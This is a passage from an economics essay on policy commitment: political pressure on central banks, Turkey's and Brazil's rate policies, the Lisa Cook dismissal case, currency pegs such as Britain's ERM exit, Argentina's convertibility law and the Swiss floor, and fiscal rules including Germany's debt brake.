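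Some larger figures seem to be much the same estimate applied to more pressure. An earlier version, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, says that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by more than 8 per cent. That would be about 17 interactions. Maryland Today puts the rise from all of Nixon's pressure in 1971 at 16 per cent over the following decade.

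Prices rose but economic activity did not increase, much as the theory of the inflation bias predicts. The earlier version also found that pressure on the Fed raises expected inflation more than an ordinary loosening of monetary policy does. People may take a president's success in pushing the Fed as a sign of how it will behave later.

These results depend heavily on how the model identifies pressure. As Handlan (2024) explains in *Discussion*, the model requires contact and inflation to rise while interest rates fall. The initial rise in inflation is therefore an assumption, and only its size and duration are findings. Handlan also raises the problem that inflation in the 1970s had many causes. In August 1971 Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold and froze wages and prices, so the quarters that define pressure in the model were unusual in other ways. The evidence that pressure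 causes lasting inflation is fairly good, but I would not rely much on a figure as exact as 16 per cent.

Financial markets also respond to public pressure on central banks. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Gómez-Cram, Kind and colleagues (2023) studied tweets in which Donald Trump criticised the Fed during his first term. They compared the prices of federal funds futures, contracts whose price depends on the Fed's future interest rate, so close to each tweet, before and after, that other news was unlikely to explain the change. The average tweet lowered the expected interest rate by only about 0.003 percentage points, and all the tweets together lowered it by about 0.1 percentage points. Traders evidently thought the president had some influence, but not much.

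Political pressure on central banks is common elsewhere too. *Jawboning the Fed* describes a dataset by Carola Binder covering 118 central banks, in which pressure for easier money is associated with higher inflation afterwards. Studies of the German and Czech central banks and the early ECB found that policy tended to move after political signals. These correlations are weaker evidence than the tweets, since politicians and central bankers may both be reacting to the same economic news.

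### Turkey and Brazil, 2021 to 2023

On 18 March 2021 Turkey's central bank raised its interest rate from 17 to 19 per cent to fight inflation of about 16 per cent. Two days later President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed its governor, Naci Ağbal, who had been in the job for less than five months. When markets opened, the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent before recovering some of the loss. The new governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, began cutting rates in September.

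| Date | Interest rate, per cent | Annual inflation, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 19 | 16 |
| December 2021 | 14 | 36 |
| October 2022 | 10.5 | 85.5 |
| June 2023 | 15 | 38 |
| May 2024 | 50 | 75 |

A dollar cost about 7 lira before the dismissal and about 19 in early 2023. After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new finance minister and another new governor, who began raising rates. Inflation rose again as the lira fell further, then came down to about 31 per cent by the end of 2025.

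Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee (2022), in *Exchange Rate and Inflation under Weak Monetary Policy*, treat Turkey as an unusually clean experiment because the change in policy came from the president's beliefs rather than the state of the economy. In the standard model they use, a central bank controls inflation only if it raises its interest rate by more than inflation has risen. Turkey's central bank eventually lowered its rate while inflation rose, and the results were about as bad as the model predicts.

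Turkish law named price stability as the central bank's main goal throughout, so an index based on that part of the law would not have shown the change. Governor turnover would have shown it, because Turkey changed governors four times in the four years to June 2023, a higher rate than Cukierman and colleagues recorded for Argentina.

Erdoğan had said for years that high interest rates cause inflation. A president who believes this will cut rates even if he doesn't want to surprise people, so the cause was not quite the one in Kydland and Prescott's theory. Turkey mostly shows that independence can protect a country from a leader's mistakes.

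Brazil, by contrast, passed a law in February 2021 that gave its central bank governor a fixed four-year term that didn't coincide with the president's. On 17 March, the day before Turkey's last increase, the bank raised its rate from 2 to 2.75 per cent, and by August 2022 the rate was 13.75 per cent. Inflation peaked at about 12 per cent in April 2022 and was close to 3 per cent in June 2023. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who took office in January 2023, complained repeatedly about high interest rates, but the bank did not begin to cut them until August of that year.

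Turkey and Brazil faced the same rise in world energy and food prices, so that rise can't explain why Turkey's inflation peaked at seven times Brazil's. Two countries aren't enough to prove a general rule, though, and Brazil's central bank had raised rates sharply in the past without a legal guarantee of independence.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Inflation also surged where central banks' independence was secure, so independence doesn't guarantee low inflation. Inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in the United States in June 2022, and at 10.6 per cent in the euro area and 11.1 per cent in Britain that October. The ECB, which had the strongest legal protection of the three central banks, did no better than the Fed.

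The theory of delegation does not imply that an independent central bank will prevent every rise in inflation, since even the ideal rule in the earlier example lets inflation rise when a shock reduces output. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, attributed most of the early surge in American inflation to energy prices, food prices and shortages of particular goods.

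Central banks also responded late. The Fed kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when consumer prices were already rising by about 8 per cent a year, and its promises about interest rates in 2020 and 2021 may have contributed to the delay. But the delay looks more like a forecasting error, which an independent bank can make as easily as a finance ministry, than like giving in to the temptation to allow inflation. In June 2021 the median Fed policymaker expected inflation of 2.1 per cent in 2022, on the measure the Fed uses for its target, and it turned out to be nearly 6.

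Expectations of future inflation are a better test of credibility. In the University of Michigan's survey, the annual inflation Americans expected over the next five to ten years never rose much above 3 per cent in 2022, compared with close to 10 per cent in early 1980. Inflation then fell from 9.1 to 3 per cent in a year while unemployment stayed below 4 per cent. Under Volcker, a fall of about 10 percentage points had come with a deep recession.

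The Fed's reputation probably deserves some of the credit for the difference. If workers had expected 9 per cent inflation to last, they would have demanded raises to match. But shortages ended and energy prices fell for reasons unrelated to the Fed, and those changes would have lowered inflation anyway. Inflation also did not return fully to target. In October 2026 the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said it had been above the 2 per cent goal for close to six years (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). A passing shock becomes a less convincing explanation the longer inflation stays above the goal.

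### The dispute over Lisa Cook

The Fed's seven governors hold a majority of the 12 votes on US interest rates. They serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president can fill only two seats in four years unless governors leave early. The law allows a president to dismiss governors only "for cause". A president who could dismiss them at will could replace that majority as fast as the Senate confirmed successors.

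On 25 August 2025 President Trump, who wanted much lower interest rates, tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook. He cited allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed, which she denies. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook sued, and a court let her stay in office while the case continued.

The Supreme Court upheld that order by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* on 29 June 2026. Its account of the law's purpose is close to the argument for commitment. The Court wrote that Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, and then realised it "would have to tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to a separate bank. The Court also worried that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal, governors would know it when they voted, even if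 none was ever dismissed.

The ruling protects the Fed less than this language suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that judges can review a governor's dismissal, that a governor must receive notice and a chance to respond before being dismissed, and that the for-cause protection is constitutional. The Court set a "substantial threshold" for cause but did not decide whether the allegations against Cook met it.

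On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court let the president dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission and struck down the similar protection she had relied on. The Fed is so far the only exception to the new rule. The majority justified the exception by citing the history of the early national banks, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority in *Cook*, had called an earlier attempt to set the Fed apart a "puzzle", according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said* (2025). One changed vote could have produced a different result.

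The White House soon tried again, telling Cook in August 2026 that Trump was considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In October he set up a three-member committee to hear the allegations, made up of his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook declined in November to appear and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The hearing is now set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

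Meanwhile, the courts have let Cook keep her vote for more than 15 months. Rogoff argued that delay alone could make delegation useful, but this delay may be too short if wage agreements and loans run for several years.

### A new chair and higher interest rates

Trump could also influence the Fed in the ordinary way, by choosing its next chair. Warsh took over in May 2026. At his first meeting in June, the Fed held its rate at 3.5 to 3.75 per cent, although Trump had called for "1% and maybe lower". Levin (2026), in *Warsh just passed his first independence test at the Fed*, noted that consumer prices were then 4.2 per cent higher than a year earlier. According to Rugaber (2026), in *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*, Warsh said on 1 July that anyone who thought the Fed would accept inflation above 2 per cent would "be disappointed".

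In September the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point, its first increase in three years. The vote was 12 to 0, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike* (2026). Trump wanted the opposite, so the increase is some evidence of the Fed's independence.

The October meeting is harder to interpret. *Federal Reserve expected to tap brakes on rate hikes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Trump's allies had urged the Fed not to raise rates just before the midterm elections. The Fed held rates steady, and Warsh said the committee wanted more information. *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026) reports that two members, including Cook, voted for an increase, so the threat of dismissal had evidently not made her vote for easier money.

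Five months is too short to judge a new chair. In Barro's model, uncommitted bankers behave exactly like committed ones in their first years. High inflation also gave Warsh good reason to raise rates whatever he thought of the president's wishes. A harder test would come if inflation were close to target and unemployment were rising before an election.

Investors have stayed fairly calm. When Trump announced Cook's dismissal in August 2025, short-term US interest rates fell and long-term ones rose, both by small amounts. Rates would move in those directions if people expected easier policy now and more inflation later. In October 2026 Warsh described inflation expectations as anchored, meaning that people still expected inflation to return to about 2 per cent, but a central banker has an incentive to say so whether or not it is true. If investors are calm because they expect the courts to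 protect the Fed, we cannot infer much from their calm about what would happen if the courts stopped doing so.

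## 1979 to 2015: exchange-rate pegs and promises with an exit

If people don't trust a government to keep inflation low, it can fix its currency to that of a country whose central bank they do trust. While the exchange rate holds, the prices of traded goods can't rise much faster at home than in the other country. In 1979 eight members of the European Community fixed their currencies to one another in the European Monetary System (EMS), which in practice tied the other currencies to the German mark. The European Council (1978) set limits of 2.25 per cent on either side of each agreed rate, or up to 6 per cent for currencies that had been floating.

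In November 1978, Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, explained the attraction of an exchange-rate peg to the council of the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, at a closed meeting. He said governments find it "exceedingly unpleasant" to meet at a weekend and announce on Monday morning that they have devalued, and he expected the fear of that embarrassment to discipline them. The transcript is in the Bundesbank's *EMS* (1978) papers.

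A permanent peg to a currency with no inflation works like the earlier rule of zero inflation every year, with an average loss of 12.5 in the running example. It has the same weakness in a recession, so a country may want to be able to suspend the peg in emergencies. Bordo and Kydland argue in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* that the gold standard before 1914 allowed this. A government could stop exchanging its currency for gold during a war, on the understanding that it would resume at the old price afterwards.

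### When is it worth overriding a promise?

Robert Flood and Peter Isard proposed in 1989 that a central bank should follow a simple rule in normal times and use discretion after a shock above a stated size. Someone must then ensure that the bank uses discretion only after such shocks. Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) replaced the stated size with a penalty. The government appoints a conservative central banker but can override or dismiss that banker if it accepts a fixed penalty, such as a public row.

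Suppose the banker is the one from the earlier example, with a weight of 0.14 on output, and overriding the banker adds 6 to the government's loss. People expect inflation of about 0.6 per cent. After a shock, the inflation the government wants may differ from the inflation the banker would choose. Under the loss formula used so far, a gap of d percentage points adds 1.5d² to the government's loss. The government will override the banker if the gap is more than 2 points, because 1.5 × 2² = 6. The banker knows this and would rather compromise than be overruled.

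| Shock to output | Inflation the government wants | Inflation the banker prefers | Government's gain from overriding | Inflation the banker sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| −3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| −6 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| −9 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 12.3 | 2.5 |

The banker sets policy freely until output falls by about 5 per cent. Each 1 per cent of lost output adds an eighth of a percentage point to inflation up to that threshold, and a third of a point beyond it. The government never has to use its power to override the banker, because the banker always adjusts policy just enough to make overriding not worthwhile. The country gets most of the benefit of a conservative banker in ordinary years and more help in a severe recession.

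### How an exit can invite an attack

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, applied the same idea to pegs and found a serious flaw. The benefit of leaving a peg depends on whether people expect the government to leave.

Suppose a government pegs its currency to one with no inflation, and its ministers would lose reputation worth 5 if they devalued. Six years in eight are ordinary, one brings a 6 per cent fall in output, and one brings a 6 per cent rise. If the government leaves the peg, it chooses the inflation it then wants.

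| Inflation people expect | Gain from leaving in an ordinary year | Gain from leaving in a recession | When the government leaves | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 18.1 | Only in a recession | 12.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 | In ordinary years too | 15 |

In both rows, the government does what people expect. If people expect it to leave the peg only in a recession, they expect little inflation, and the gain from leaving in an ordinary year is smaller than the penalty of 5 that ministers face for devaluing. If people expect it to leave in ordinary years too, they demand higher wages. Keeping the peg would then cause unemployment, so the gain from leaving rises to 6 and the government leaves. Compared with a permanent peg, the option to leave makes the country better off in the first case and worse off in the second. If the penalty were 10, only the first outcome would be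 possible.

Obstfeld's examples use a more realistic spread of shocks. In one, the same penalty for devaluing can lead to either a 13.5 or a 44.6 per cent chance of devaluation in each period, and the second outcome is worse than a peg with no exit. He found a single outcome when the government had little temptation to inflate and strongly disliked inflation, but such a government has the least need of a peg. A high enough penalty would help in theory, but Obstfeld doubted that anybody knows an economy well enough to set it. The penalty should also fall on the policymaker rather than the country, which is difficult to arrange.

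### Britain and France in 1992

Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), the part of the EMS that held currencies within their limits, in October 1990. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wanted it as a "spine" for policy on inflation. By summer 1992 inflation had fallen from more than 10 per cent to below 4, but Britain was in recession and unemployment was close to 10 per cent. Germany was keeping interest rates high to contain inflation after reunification, so Britain couldn't cut its own rates much without weakening the pound. Most British mortgages had variable rates, so any rate increase would have hurt homeowners almost at once.

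*Britain's Last Currency Crisis* (Naef, 2022) uses the Bank of England's archives to reconstruct what happened next. On 15 September the prime minister's office put the probability of a change in ERM exchange rates at "zero". That evening news agencies reported that Helmut Schlesinger, the Bundesbank's president, had said a broader realignment would have worked better than the devaluation of the Italian lira two days earlier. The pound fell below its floor overnight.

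By 9 am on 16 September 1992 the Bank of England had spent about £1 billion buying pounds. The government raised its interest rate from 10 to 12 per cent at 11 am, after a delay that suggested ministers were hesitating. At 2.15 pm it announced a further rise to 15 per cent, and at 7.30 pm the chancellor announced that Britain was leaving the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. The Bank had spent $22 billion and lost about $4.9 billion.

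The interest-rate increases were far too small to stop the selling. Five extra percentage points a year earn an investor about 0.1 per cent in a week, but an investor who sees a one-in-ten chance that the pound will fall by 10 per cent that week expects to lose 1 per cent by holding it. Sweden, which had a peg outside the ERM, raised one overnight rate to 500 per cent that September and still abandoned the peg in November. According to lecture notes from Northwestern University, speculators may attack harder if they think a central bank will be unwilling to set such high rates.

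France faced an attack at the same time but kept its peg. The Banque de France spent $35 billion between 17 and 25 September, more than Britain had spent, and bought it all back within 23 trading days at a small profit. Naef credits a government that hesitated less, stronger German support and a deeper commitment to European monetary union. On 20 September, French voters also narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the path to a single currency. But speculators returned the next summer, and in August 1993 the ERM replaced its narrow bands with limits of 15 per cent on either side of the central rate (Higgins 1993, *Was the ERM Crisis Inevitable?*). France therefore kept its exchange rate partly because its partners loosened the promise.

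The ERM had also contained a hidden exit from the start. In November 1978 the Bundesbank wrote to Schmidt that if buying weak currencies threatened price stability in Germany, it assumed the government would protect it by changing exchange rates or releasing it from the duty to intervene. The letter stayed secret for decades. On 12 September 1992 the Bundesbank relied on this understanding to stop supporting the lira, which shocked the governor of the Bank of Italy.

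The attack on the pound may have been self-fulfilling. Naef found little pressure on the pound until two days before the crisis, and his statistical model suggests that Britain might have stayed in without Schlesinger's remarks. However, his measure tracks how hard people are already selling a currency, so it can be low even when a peg is fragile. Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993), in *The Unstable EMS*, found little evidence outside Italy that rising costs had made the pegs untenable. They argued that the Maastricht Treaty encouraged attacks. To qualify for the single currency, a country had to avoid devaluing for two years. A country that speculators forced out would lose this reward for keeping interest rates high and would then cut them, which would make the attack profitable. This explains the pressure on Spain better than the pressure on Britain, which had negotiated the right to stay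 out of the single currency. Eichengreen and Naef (2023), in *Imported or Home Grown?*, report that economists still disagree about the causes.

Leaving the Exchange Rate Mechanism harmed Britain less than its government had feared. The Bank of England's interest rate had fallen to 6 per cent by January 1993, the economy recovered, and inflation stayed low under a new inflation target. A country can break a monetary promise without losing all trust, at least if it quickly makes another that it can keep.

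### Argentina's peg by law

Argentina tried to make its peg almost impossible to leave. Consumer prices had risen by more than 2,000 per cent in 1990, and in March 1991 Congress passed a convertibility law that fixed the currency to the US dollar at a rate only Congress could change. From 1992 one peso was worth one dollar, and the central bank had to back the cash it issued with dollar assets, though these could include some of the Argentine government's own dollar bonds. Inflation fell below 5 per cent by 1994, and the peg survived a banking panic in 1995 that helped push unemployment above 18 per cent.

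Because people trusted the peg, they and the government borrowed in dollars. A devaluation would have bankrupted many borrowers, so each new dollar loan raised the cost of leaving. This was close to the prohibitive cost Obstfeld had suggested, except that it fell on the whole country.

A recession began in Argentina in 1998, and Brazil, its largest trading partner, let its currency fall in January 1999. Under the peg, Argentina could regain its competitiveness only if wages and prices fell, which they did very slowly. The government needed to keep borrowing, and its debts became harder to bear as lenders came to doubt the peg and demanded higher interest. In 2001 it passed a law requiring a balanced budget and another declaring bank deposits untouchable, but depositors kept withdrawing their money. The reserves covered cash but only a fraction of deposits, and on 1 December the government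 limited withdrawals to 250 pesos a week.

Argentina's president resigned on 20 December 2001 after deadly riots, his successor stopped paying the government's foreign debts, and Congress ended convertibility in January 2002. By the middle of the year a dollar cost almost 4 pesos. Output fell by 11 per cent in 2002, and unemployment passed 20 per cent. The convertibility law had probably helped the peg to last for a decade, but the arrangements that made the peg hard to abandon also made its end disastrous.

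### The Swiss floor

Switzerland had the opposite problem in 2011, when investors frightened by the euro area's debt crisis bought so many francs that the currency nearly reached parity with the euro. This hurt exporters and threatened to push prices down. On 6 September the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let a euro cost less than 1.20 francs and would buy unlimited foreign currency to prevent it.

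A central bank that is holding its currency down can't run out of money to buy foreign currency, because it pays with money it creates. The Swiss National Bank's foreign reserves roughly doubled to about 500 billion francs by the end of 2014, three-quarters of a year's national output. By then investors expected the European Central Bank to start large bond purchases, which would weaken the euro and require the Swiss to buy many more euros.

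The bank reaffirmed the floor on 18 December 2014. On 12 January 2015 its vice-chairman told Swiss television that the floor would remain the cornerstone of policy. Three days later the bank abolished it. The franc briefly rose by about 30 per cent or more against the euro. The bank lost about 50 billion francs in the first half of the year, mostly because its foreign assets were worth less in francs. Consumer prices fell by about 1 per cent in 2015, but Switzerland avoided a deep recession.

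The reaffirmations were very weak evidence of what officials planned to do. If officials had admitted that they might abandon the floor, investors would have bought francs immediately, so officials had to deny it whatever their plans. The British government's "zero" in 1992 was no more informative, for the same reason.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has kept its currency at about 7.80 to the US dollar since October 1983 through a currency board, which issues local money only in exchange for US dollars at a fixed rate. When people sell Hong Kong dollars, the authorities take them out of circulation and interest rates rise automatically, whereas the British government had to choose each increase in public. On 23 October 1997, during the Asian financial crisis, Hong Kong's overnight rate briefly reached about 280 per cent.

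In August 1998 speculators sold both the Hong Kong dollar and Hong Kong shares, expecting high interest rates to push share prices down. The government bought shares worth about US$15 billion, and the attack failed. Keeping the peg still hurt the economy badly. Consumer prices fell by roughly 15 per cent between 1998 and 2004, home prices fell by more than 60 per cent from their peak, and unemployment rose from about 2 per cent to more than 8 per cent.

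Argentina fixed its exchange rate by statute. Hong Kong's constitution requires full backing for its currency, but no statute fixes the rate at 7.80, so a legal guarantee can't explain why its peg outlasted Argentina's. Hong Kong's government had almost no debt and held reserves worth several times the cash in circulation, so it never had to persuade foreign lenders to keep financing it. Wages and rents also fell faster than in Argentina. Hong Kong's leaders didn't face a general election, which may have made it easier for them to accept years of falling prices.

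### Why some promises held

Reserves help a government survive an attack, but they don't decide the outcome alone. Britain could have borrowed more, and the Swiss could have created francs indefinitely. Both left because they were no longer willing to accept the consequences of staying. The Swiss National Bank's concern about the size of its reserves also had limits, since it bought foreign currency worth several hundred billion francs in the years after it abandoned the floor.

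The domestic burden of keeping a peg explains more, but the argument is circular if the only evidence that the burden was too heavy is that the government abandoned the peg. The explanation is useful only if outsiders could have seen the burden beforehand. In Britain they could, because the recession, the variable-rate mortgages and the government's lukewarm interest in monetary union were all public. In Hong Kong the burden was at least as visible, but speculators who bet that it would prove too heavy lost.

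The gold standard's exit worked better than the later ones because everyone could see the reason for using it. A government that suspended gold payments in a war did not show that it had stopped caring about stable money, and it could keep its reputation by returning to the old price. Nobody could check whether Switzerland's reserves had become too large, or when the Bundesbank would consider its own stability under threat. Escape clauses in deficit rules and in AI developers' pledges to pause have the same problem.

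A published condition for leaving might not have saved the later pegs. If Britain had promised to leave once its reserves fell below a certain level, speculators could have sold pounds until they did. The gold standard allowed countries to leave in wartime, and speculators could not start a war. An escape clause is therefore safest when outsiders can verify the condition and those who would profit from an exit cannot bring it about.

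## 1985 to 2026: rules that limit government deficits and debt

Argentina's peg failed partly because its government had to keep borrowing. Many governments have tried to limit borrowing directly, with fiscal rules that cap the deficit, the debt or public spending. Only seven countries had such a rule in 1990 (Yared 2019, *Rising Government Debt*), but 122 had one by the end of 2024 (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues 2025, *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, International Monetary Fund).

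### Why governments borrow more than they would like

Debt in rich countries has grown faster than their economies since the mid-1970s, and Yared argues that wars and recessions explain only part of the rise. Governments knew their populations were ageing and should have paid down debt to prepare, but the countries that aged fastest, such as Japan, tended to borrow the most. Yared therefore proposes political explanations, including turnover in office.

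Suppose two parties each have an even chance of governing in any future year, and each cares only about the projects it chooses. The party in power can borrow 100 for its projects now, which will leave next year's government with 110 less to spend. It gains 100 and expects to lose only 55, since half the time the loss will fall on its rival's projects, so it borrows. But the same party doesn't want next year's government to borrow 100 and leave the following year's government with 110 less. It has an even chance of governing in each of those years, so it would expect to gain 50 and lose 55. Whichever party is in office next year will borrow anyway, because it will then face the same choice that this year's government faces now.

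Economists call this present bias. The government in the example gives every future year half the weight of the present, so every year it wants to put off thrift until the next. Yared lists other causes with the same effect. Older voters may care less about distant costs, and when several parties share the cost of new debt, each considers only its own share.

This problem would exist even if nobody outside government formed any expectations, unlike the flood-plain problem. That makes it closer to the problem of Strotz's saver, with elections taking the place of changing tastes. It also suggests that governments will readily agree to limits that mostly bind their successors.

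### A ceiling that governments sometimes break

A limit strict enough to stop overborrowing may also stop a government from borrowing in a crisis. Legislators can't list every emergency in advance, so they can't write an exception for each one. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2022) ask which rule is best when only the government knows how badly it needs the money, and when penalties for breaking the rule, such as higher interest rates on public debt, are limited and also hurt the public.

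Under fairly general conditions, the best rule is a deficit ceiling with the largest available penalty for any breach. Milder penalties would do less harm but also deter less. The best ceiling is sometimes one that governments will break.

An invented example shows why. Society wants a deficit of 2 per cent of GDP (a year's national output) in ordinary years and 6 per cent in a crisis. The government gives future costs half their proper weight, so it wants 4 per cent and 12 per cent. Society's loss is half the square of the gap between the deficit it wants and the actual deficit, and the worst available penalty adds 8 to that loss. The government also gives the penalty half weight, and the lowest ceiling it will obey in a crisis is 8 per cent.

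| Ceiling | Deficit in ordinary years | Deficit in a crisis | Average loss, crisis one year in 20 | Average loss, crisis one year in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 8 per cent, never broken | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 per cent, broken in every crisis | 2 | 12 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

If crises are rare, the strict ceiling is better, because the discipline in ordinary years is worth an occasional breach and its penalty. If they are more common, society does better with a looser ceiling that the government always respects. A penalty of 50 would be enough to hold the government to 2 per cent even in a crisis, and with one crisis in 20 years the average loss would fall to 0.4. Halac and Yared conclude that countries with weak enforcement should set looser limits and still expect more breaches.

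So a broken limit doesn't prove the rule was a mistake. But this argument holds only if breaking the limit brings the penalty. A government that expected no penalty would also borrow 4 per cent in ordinary years, and the strict ceiling would achieve nothing.

Sometimes the penalty for breaking a rule is that later governments stop following it too. Yared describes how Chile's government broke its rule in 2009 and the next administration continued to ignore it. A government that fears this may obey the rule to avoid setting a precedent. *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Halac and Yared, 2025) describes countries moving between periods of restraint and periods of overspending, with the changes coming during crises, when the need for money is greatest.

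### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act

In December 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, named after its Senate sponsors. It set a limit on the federal deficit that would fall to zero by 1991. If forecasts put the deficit more than $10 billion over the limit, automatic cuts would close the gap, half from defence and half from other programmes. Congress exempted public pensions, interest payments and many programmes for the poor, so the cuts would fall heavily on the remaining programmes.

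| Fiscal year | Limit in the 1985 law, $ billion | Limit in the 1987 law, $ billion | Actual deficit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1993 | | 0 | 255 |

The first automatic cuts, in March 1986, reduced spending on the affected programmes by between 4 and 5 per cent. In July the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress could remove had no power to order such cuts. Congress repaired the law in September 1987 by giving that power to the White House budget office. It also postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993, because meeting the old limit for 1988 would have required cutting the deficit by more than a quarter in a year.

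In 1990 the economy weakened and the government had to pay for the failure of hundreds of savings banks. The automatic cuts due for 1991 would have reduced many programmes by about a third, including parts of the defence budget, while American troops were deploying to the Persian Gulf. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the law instead. The threat of such severe cuts was not credible, because the people who would have had to accept them could also repeal them. The cuts also depended on a forecast made near the start of the fiscal year, so no further cuts followed if the deficit later exceeded that forecast.

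The 1990 law capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. Congress controls those decisions, but a recession can widen the deficit whatever Congress does. The caps held fairly well while deficits lasted, and the budget reached a surplus in 1998, though much of the improvement came from tax increases and an economic boom. Congress then began to evade the caps, for example by classifying part of the cost of the 2000 census as emergency spending. Yared notes that Congress passed new caps in 2011 and raised them in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

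### Europe's 3 per cent limit

Countries that share a currency have another reason to limit each other's borrowing, because one country's debts can raise interest rates for the others or spread financial trouble to them. The Maastricht Treaty set limits of 3 per cent of GDP for deficits and 60 per cent for debt. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had demanded, added a timetable for correcting breaches and possible fines of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP.

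France and Germany, the two largest members, were the first serious test of the rules. Both exceeded the 3 per cent limit in 2002, when their economies were weak, and had deficits of about 4 per cent in 2003. The European Commission proposed moving both a step closer to fines, but the finance ministers, who had to approve this, suspended the procedures on 25 November 2003. Each country could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004 but did not require the ministers to adopt the Commission's proposals. In 2005 governments widened the list of circumstances that could excuse a deficit above the limit.

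After the Greek debt crisis, EU governments tried to make penalties harder to block. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine proposed by the European Commission takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. Enforcement then depended on whether the Commission would propose a fine. In 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, but the Commission recommended fines of zero and the ministers accepted.

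In March 2020 the EU activated a general escape clause because of the pandemic. Like war under the gold standard, a pandemic was a safe condition for suspending the rules. Restoring them was harder. The EU kept the clause open until the end of 2023, citing the war in Ukraine after the pandemic had eased. Alonso and colleagues report that governments in West Africa's monetary union suspended their common rules in April 2020 and have never formally restored them.

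A 2024 reform kept the 3 and 60 per cent limits but gave each country its own ceiling on spending growth, over a plan of four or seven years. Like the American change of 1990, it targets spending, which governments control more directly than deficits. But a spending path negotiated for each country is harder for voters to follow than a single number. In 2025 the EU let countries exceed their ceilings by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year until 2028 to spend more on defence. Fifteen governments had permission by July, and Germany received it in October.

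### Germany's debt brake

Germany wrote a stricter rule into its constitution in 2009. This debt brake limited the federal government's structural deficit, the part that remains after adjusting for booms and recessions, to 0.35 per cent of GDP. The limit applied in full from 2016, and from 2020 the federal states could run no structural deficit at all. The politicians who adopted the rule thus left the strictest years to later governments, as one would expect from the example of the two parties. Parliament could suspend the limit in an emergency if it also adopted a repayment plan. Changing the rule required two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

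For a decade Germany's debt brake was easy to obey, because growth was steady and interest rates were very low. Public debt fell from more than 80 per cent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019. Parliament then suspended the limit from 2020 to 2022. The government also moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing rights into a climate fund, to spend in later years when the brake would apply again. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled the transfer void, and the government had to rewrite its budget and suspend the limit for 2023 as well. No finance minister had ever faced an enforcer of this kind under the EU's fiscal rules. A year later the coalition collapsed in a dispute over borrowing.

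Friedrich Merz campaigned in the February 2025 election on keeping the debt brake. Within weeks of winning, his party and the Social Democrats agreed to exempt defence and related security spending above 1 per cent of GDP, create a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects, and let the federal states borrow up to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Parties that might have blocked the change were about to hold more than a third of the seats, so the outgoing parliament passed it on 18 March, a week before the new one met.

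Part of this was a response to unforeseen events, so that part was not a case of time inconsistency. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Europeans had new doubts about American protection. But the defence exemption has no upper limit or end date, and a government that wants to spend more on other things now has a reason to describe that spending as defence.

Dullien (2026), an economist at a research institute linked to the trade unions, puts the resulting room for borrowing at 4 per cent of GDP a year, including 2.5 per cent of GDP for defence. The defence exemption would take public debt to almost 100 per cent of GDP by 2050. The federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) calculates in its *Analyse zur Lage der Bundesfinanzen für die Beratungen zum Bundeshaushalt 2026* that federal spending, including special funds, will be almost 75 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2019.

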